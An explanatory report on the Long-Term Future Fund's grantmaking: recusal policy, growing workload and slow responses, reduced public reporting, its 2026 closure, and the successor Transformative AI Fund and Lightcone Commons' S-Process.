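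Commenters feared that the disclosure rules would deter people from applying if a grant might expose their romantic history, and would put off donors by mentioning drug use and partners' partners. Habryka preferred a specific policy because more than half of the most concrete conflicts of interest he had seen lead to abuses of power came from romantic relationships, which the organisations' general policies had left almost entirely unaddressed. He also acknowledged that, because the fund did not publish rejections, nobody outside it would learn when a manager had helped to reject a rival or a former partner.

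A later policy for all of EA Funds, which Vollmer published in a beta version, came closer to the critics' position. It covered any relationship that could seriously bias a manager's judgement or appear to, and suggested recusal by default. For the closest ties, such as a partner or best friend, the committee voted in the application's own document instead of the usual database. Colleagues could still ask the recused manager for information or an opinion, as they would ask a referee. If recusal left nobody able to evaluate the application, the fund would try to pass it to another good grantmaker. If that failed, the fund preferred to let a conflicted manager decide rather than make no decision or a much worse one, but the chair and the head of EA Funds had to discuss the case first. One grantmaker said that managers were usually recused with certainty for romantic relationships, very likely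 for shared work or housing, and probably for close friendships.

Recusal rules deal with one manager and one applicant at a time, but a former fund manager raised a broader worry in 2023. The manager, who had left the committee because of other duties and decided not to return, had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles "with relatively little supervision" and gave a fair amount of power to fund managers with little time, training or support. The former manager wanted EA Funds to recruit from a wider pool and hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. That would weaken Habryka's argument against recusal, since a full-time colleague could spend days getting to know an unfamiliar project. The fund would also lose some of the specialist knowledge for which it had chosen its part-time managers.

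### What happened to the projects

The fund did little to check systematically whether its managers had judged well. Habryka said in 2019 that proper follow-ups would take too much time, and that he planned to examine old grants when their recipients applied again. That plan left out recipients who never reapplied, including those whose projects failed and those who found better funding elsewhere. In 2023 Zhang said that competent grantmakers should carefully evaluate past grants and estimate in detail what their grants were worth, and that funders in effective altruism, including the LTFF, fell short.

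Some of the disputed grants looked better later. One commenter had dismissed the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles in April 2019 as paying for "unsuccessful youtube videos" about AI safety. The fund renewed its support in November 2020, and Bergal later named Miles among its great grants, but both judgements came from inside the fund. Zhang, who had not yet joined the fund, said in December 2020 that quite a few of the April 2019 grants that Zhang would have ranked as most suspicious when they were announced now seemed good. This is a point in favour of managers who ignore donors' first impressions, but it rests on one person's memory of how the grants had looked 20 months earlier.

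One rejected application also provides some evidence. Jeffrey Ladish had asked for five months' funding to find out whether a project to help civilisation recover from collapse would be feasible. Habryka thought the question worth studying but did not recommend the grant. Ladish later reported in the same thread having spent a couple of months on the subject anyway, and concluded that most collapses seemed likely to be temporary, that only states had the resources to make much difference, and that other work was a better use of the applicant's skills. The fund had avoided paying for a project that Ladish then dropped. But Ladish had promised a well-argued negative answer as one possible result, so this does not show that the grant would have been wasted.

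Comparing the LTFF with bolder funders would test the case for risk-taking more directly. If backing one person's enthusiasm works, the best grants should be good enough to make up for more failures. In 2023, Zhang had the impression that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants varied more in quality than the LTFF's, and that some were rather bad, without clearly including more great successes. Zhang called this a low-rigour guess and worked for one of the two funds at the time.

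The LTFF's scores cannot show how much a decision depended on who investigated, because colleagues read the investigator's assessment before voting. A fund could test this by having a second manager investigate 20 applications without seeing the first manager's notes. Habryka estimated that an investigation takes five to ten hours, so the test would take 100–200 hours.

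## Speed and workload: how the vote shrank and what replaced it

Giving each application to one investigator saves a committee a lot of time. Suppose an investigation takes four hours and a colleague needs 20 minutes to read the write-up and vote. One investigator and two voters then spend four hours and 40 minutes per application, compared with twelve hours if all three investigated it. Dropping the two votes would save only another 40 minutes, a seventh of the time that remains. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) still eventually dropped many of these votes, because its applications grew much faster than its staff.

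### Four times as many applications

In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. The work probably grew even faster than the number of applications, because the share funded rose from 16 to 30 per cent and a grant takes more correspondence and paperwork than a rejection.

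Part of the growth was deliberate. Bergal had pushed for the switch to rolling applications, an idea Bergal credited to Ozzie Gooen. Hardly any other funder in the field would consider any kind of project at any time, and Bergal believed the change brought in good projects that other funders would have missed. But the switch was harder on the managers. Those with other jobs had been able to clear a few busy weeks for rounds three times a year, but now they had to track many separate deadlines and put in steady hours all year.

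The collapse of FTX in November 2022 brought more applicants and left less money for them, which made each decision harder. The fund also lost a manager who sat on the parent charity's board and, because of the collapse, no longer had time for grants. In all, five permanent managers left between mid-2020 and mid-2023, generally to focus on their other work. Guest managers filled some of the gaps, but newcomers needed more of the chair's time.

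A fund manager said in Zhang's question session of September 2023 that the fund's entire capacity was around 1.5 full-time equivalents. At 40 hours a week and 48 weeks a year, that is 2,880 hours, or 3.3 hours for each of the 878 applications. The managers rejected some of these at first glance. The payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues for January 2022 to April 2023 gives an acceptance rate of 37.4 per cent with such rejections and 50 per cent without them, so these were about a quarter of the total. If they took no time, each remaining application got about 4.4 hours. Even this is probably too high, because the managers also had to recruit colleagues, raise money and deal with grantees. Habryka had said in 2019 that an unfamiliar applicant needed at least five hours and often ten.

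The same fund manager guessed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350–450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff. That is roughly 50 grants per person, compared with more than 160 at the LTFF. A colleague replied that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants were 10–20 times larger, and a larger grant deserves more scrutiny. The comparison gives an idea of how little time LTFF managers had for each grant, but it doesn't show that the LTFF was three times as efficient.

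### One investigator and the chair

By 2023 the committee vote had largely disappeared from routine decisions. One fund manager wrote in Zhang's session that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then did a sanity check. Bergal also described this as the default for most applications. But another answer in the same session was that two or three people typically rated an application, and that the number tended to be higher for grants that were large, risky or close to the funding threshold. The person who gave this answer warned that it was based on personal observation and could be off.

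Both answers can be true. An investigator and a chair make two people, and contested applications would raise the average. Managers' memories also over-represent the applications that many people scored, because more managers worked on them. If 70 of 100 applications had one rater, 20 had two and ten had four, not counting the chair, the average would be 1.5 raters. But if every manager recalled the applications he or she had worked on, the average number of raters they remembered would be about 2.1, or about three people with the chair.

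Checking so many decisions made the chair a bottleneck. At 878 applications a year, the fund received about 17 a week. Spending only 15 minutes on each would take the chair more than four hours a week, and the fund's managers typically worked three to ten. The chair also had to assign applications and chase late decisions, and Bergal was doing all this alongside a job at Open Philanthropy. Zhang attributed some of the fund's dysfunction to Bergal's uncertainty about whether the LTFF was a better use of time than that job.

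Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame and saw several possible fixes. The fund could hire a full-time chair, or let experienced managers check the decisions of newer ones. It could also go back to rounds, or become a collection of independent grantmakers. With only a few months left as chair, Bergal concentrated on recruiting and left any restructuring to a successor. Recruiting was difficult, particularly in technical AI safety, because the people the fund wanted generally preferred to do their own work. Bergal wasn't convinced they should do otherwise, and admitted to not being very good at persuading them.

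### Slow answers and missed deadlines

Bergal and colleagues report a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. As of 2023, the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, although a few extreme cases could shift it a lot. A gap this large means that some applicants waited a very long time. For example, if 90 out of 100 applicants hear back after an average of 30 days and the overall mean is 54, the other ten wait an average of nine months.

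Meanwhile the fund's website promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. A commenter in Zhang's session pointed out that the average included many easy decisions, and that applicants sometimes had to send several emails after a deadline had passed to learn the status of their applications. The commenter thought that donors looking for an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere if the fund couldn't get this right. Zhang called the criticism very fair. Parikh disagreed. He had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, another grantmaker, and thought the LTFF compared well for a fund that relied mostly on part-time staff and took applications all year.

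Someone with long experience of nonprofit fundraising guessed that 80 per cent of institutional funders took longer than two months, and that the average was more like three to six months. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the LTFF was slow, but not much of one against the charge that its time estimates were unreliable. An applicant who has to accept or decline a job can plan around a six-month wait much more easily than around a four-week estimate that may turn into three months.

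One manager argued that the fund would have handled the basics well if the volume of grants had not grown about fivefold in one or two years. The critic accepted that a temporary surge on that scale could cause serious trouble. Another commenter objected that eight months to two years was long enough to adapt, and suggested automatic deadline reminders, which the fund already had. Zhang thought that once people ignore one deadline, they find it easier to ignore the next, both individually and as a group. The managers planned to clear the backlog and then make people responsible for each other's deadlines. This was one of their top four priorities, though not the highest. Bergal changed the application form to warn applicants that the fund might miss their deadlines, and to encourage those in a hurry to apply elsewhere too.

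Lack of money caused further delays, since applicants who scored between the old and new thresholds had to wait while the fund looked for ways to pay for their projects.

By September 2023 the fund had recruited new guest managers and was looking for a full-time chair, and Zhang was working on EA Funds almost full-time. One participant in the session thought the fund should go back to rounds if it couldn't find a chair within a few months. The extra hours should have helped, but EA Funds as a whole still had only two full-time employees in 2025.

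### Less discussion and fewer reports

As the workload grew, the managers talked to each other less. Bergal suspected that the LTFF had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine", words that Zhang later quoted. When someone asked which grants caused the most controversy, a manager answered that the committee had been too busy to discuss grants much, so few disagreements had come up. Managers who never compare their views don't find out where they disagree, and a new manager has little chance to learn from the others.

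The public explanations shrank too. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) report had shorter write-ups than earlier ones because there were more grants and the managers had limited time. It proposed writing one sentence about most future grants and more about large or particularly interesting ones. Bergal then stopped requiring payout reports, and the fund listed its grants in a database instead. She had hoped that individual managers would still write about their decisions, but later thought it was obvious that they wouldn't without active encouragement.

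The fund also stopped requiring every grant to be public. Payout reports resumed in 2023 with one by Bergal and colleagues that covered 16 months. In that period, 52 grantees asked to stay out of the public record. Their grants came to $1.41 million, about 12 per cent of the money paid out. A later payout report covered May 2023 to March 2024.

Bergal still defended both changes, because time saved on reports could go into making more grants and the option of privacy attracted some good applicants. That is a sensible trade-off for a fund that mainly wants to find good projects. But it meant donors could see less of the managers' reasoning at the same time that fewer colleagues were checking it through the vote.

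### The closure

In the summer of 2026, the fund managers announced that they would close the Long-Term Future Fund. The manager who wrote the announcement, speaking only personally, explained that several other grantmakers had set up large programmes for technical AI safety, career changes, policy and building up the field. The managers also had other opportunities that seemed more valuable than making grants directly. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders choose grants together. Another reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) over unusual grants. The writer found CEA's caution reasonable but did not want to keep working within it. The announcement does not attribute the closure to the voting procedure or the slow responses.

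Workload is indirectly part of the argument. The writer thought that judging many small grants goes much better with people who have dedicated time for it, whereas the LTFF had chosen part-time managers for their knowledge of the field and then needed more and more hours from them.

CEA decided against keeping the LTFF name under new managers. According to the announcement, the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team should earn its own reputation. This reasoning makes sense for a fund where a single investigator often decided the outcome.

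About $3.7 million was left. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, and planned to distribute most of that money through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to the Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that bias in choosing recipients was the bigger problem, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding.

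### The Transformative AI Fund

The Transformative AI Fund keeps the LTFF's rolling applications and small grants, but replaces the part-time committee with full-time staff. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund, and Parikh advises it. At its launch, the fund was hiring a second full-time person to spend more than 80 per cent of their time on grants. Its grants are typically less than $150,000, and it expects them to exceed $300,000 only rarely.

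Full-time staff directly address the LTFF's missed deadlines, because answering applicants is now somebody's main job. Lundin's team made quick and reliable responses a top priority, but refused to promise specific times until it could meet them. It planned to publish its first figures in a quarterly report by the end of 2026, along with write-ups of representative grants. The write-ups would restore some of the public reasoning that the LTFF had stopped publishing.

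The founders did not announce a voting rule. With two people, the obvious arrangement is one investigator and one second reader, which is about what the LTFF managed in 2023. The two will have more time for each application, but the fund has given up the range of specialist knowledge that a larger part-time committee can offer and will have to get more of it from referees and outside experts.

### Lightcone Commons and the S-Process

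Lightcone Commons does not make committee decisions at all. It uses the S-Process, which its developers built for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and also used for Lightspeed Grants, and which has distributed over $100 million. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Projects submit a short application, which they can keep editing. A screening team reads and tags each one. Evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied.
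2. Each evaluator draws up a funding order. It starts with the project where the first dollar would do the most good, and moves on to the next when more money for the first would do no better there.
3. Evaluators can explain their choices, debate them and revise their orders.
4. Each funder draws up a similar order, which can include evaluators to defer to, projects to fund directly, or both.
5. Software combines the orders. If several funders want to support the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets.
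6. Funders see the result and can adjust their plans. If one does, the others can respond. Once everyone approves, they have two months to send the money.

Suppose one funder has a budget of $300,000 and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $100,000 and would fund it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller one $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Neither has to guess what the other will do or wait, hoping the other will pay first.

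This method favors projects that one person loves and others don't. At the LTFF, scores of 5, 1 and 1 averaged 2.33, well below the 2023 threshold of 2.9. In the S-Process, an evaluator who loves the same project can rank it first and fund it with whatever money funders have entrusted to that evaluator, even if nobody else is interested. The drawback is that colleagues can argue against a grant they consider harmful but can't stop it. *Lightcone Commons* offers no veto over other funders' grants. Lightcone can only refuse to handle the payment, and the funder can still send the money directly.

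Evaluators also don't have to cover every application. Habryka expects them to spend at least 40–50 hours when they start and 20–30 hours in each later round, and encourages them to stick to subjects they know. Letting evaluators choose reduces their workload and gets more applications to people who understand them, but an application that interests nobody may get no proper investigation. Under the LTFF's procedure, every application that survived the first screening had an investigator. Lightcone Commons also made discussion optional, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund has a more structured process, in which recommenders vote on what to discuss and update their evaluations until the end of the last meeting.

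The platform is not necessarily faster either. Rounds take place every three months, and applications close two months before the recommendations come out. Someone who just missed the first deadline, 22 August 2026, would wait until about 22 January 2027 for recommendations. For urgent cases, funders can give individual grantors a budget to spend immediately. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project also receives support in the next round, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka wants most successful applicants in later rounds to receive some money within one or two weeks, though he expected few grants this fast in the first round.

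Unlike the LTFF's early volunteers, evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator who attracts $1 million earns $20,000. The platform charges another 3 per cent. The pay makes it easier for evaluators to justify spending time on the work, but it also rewards them for appealing to funders, who may not be good at judging which evaluators choose well. Funders can read the evaluators' reasoning and watch their debates before deciding whom to trust. The public may see much less, because funders and evaluators decide whether to publish their choices, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page.

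In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a first-round evaluator who had taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process four times called the platform "a strong implementation of an urgently needed and excellent idea." Habryka expected funders to distribute $15–25 million in that round, including about $2 million from the LTFF. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already used the S-Process for larger sums. Its 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had estimated, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).
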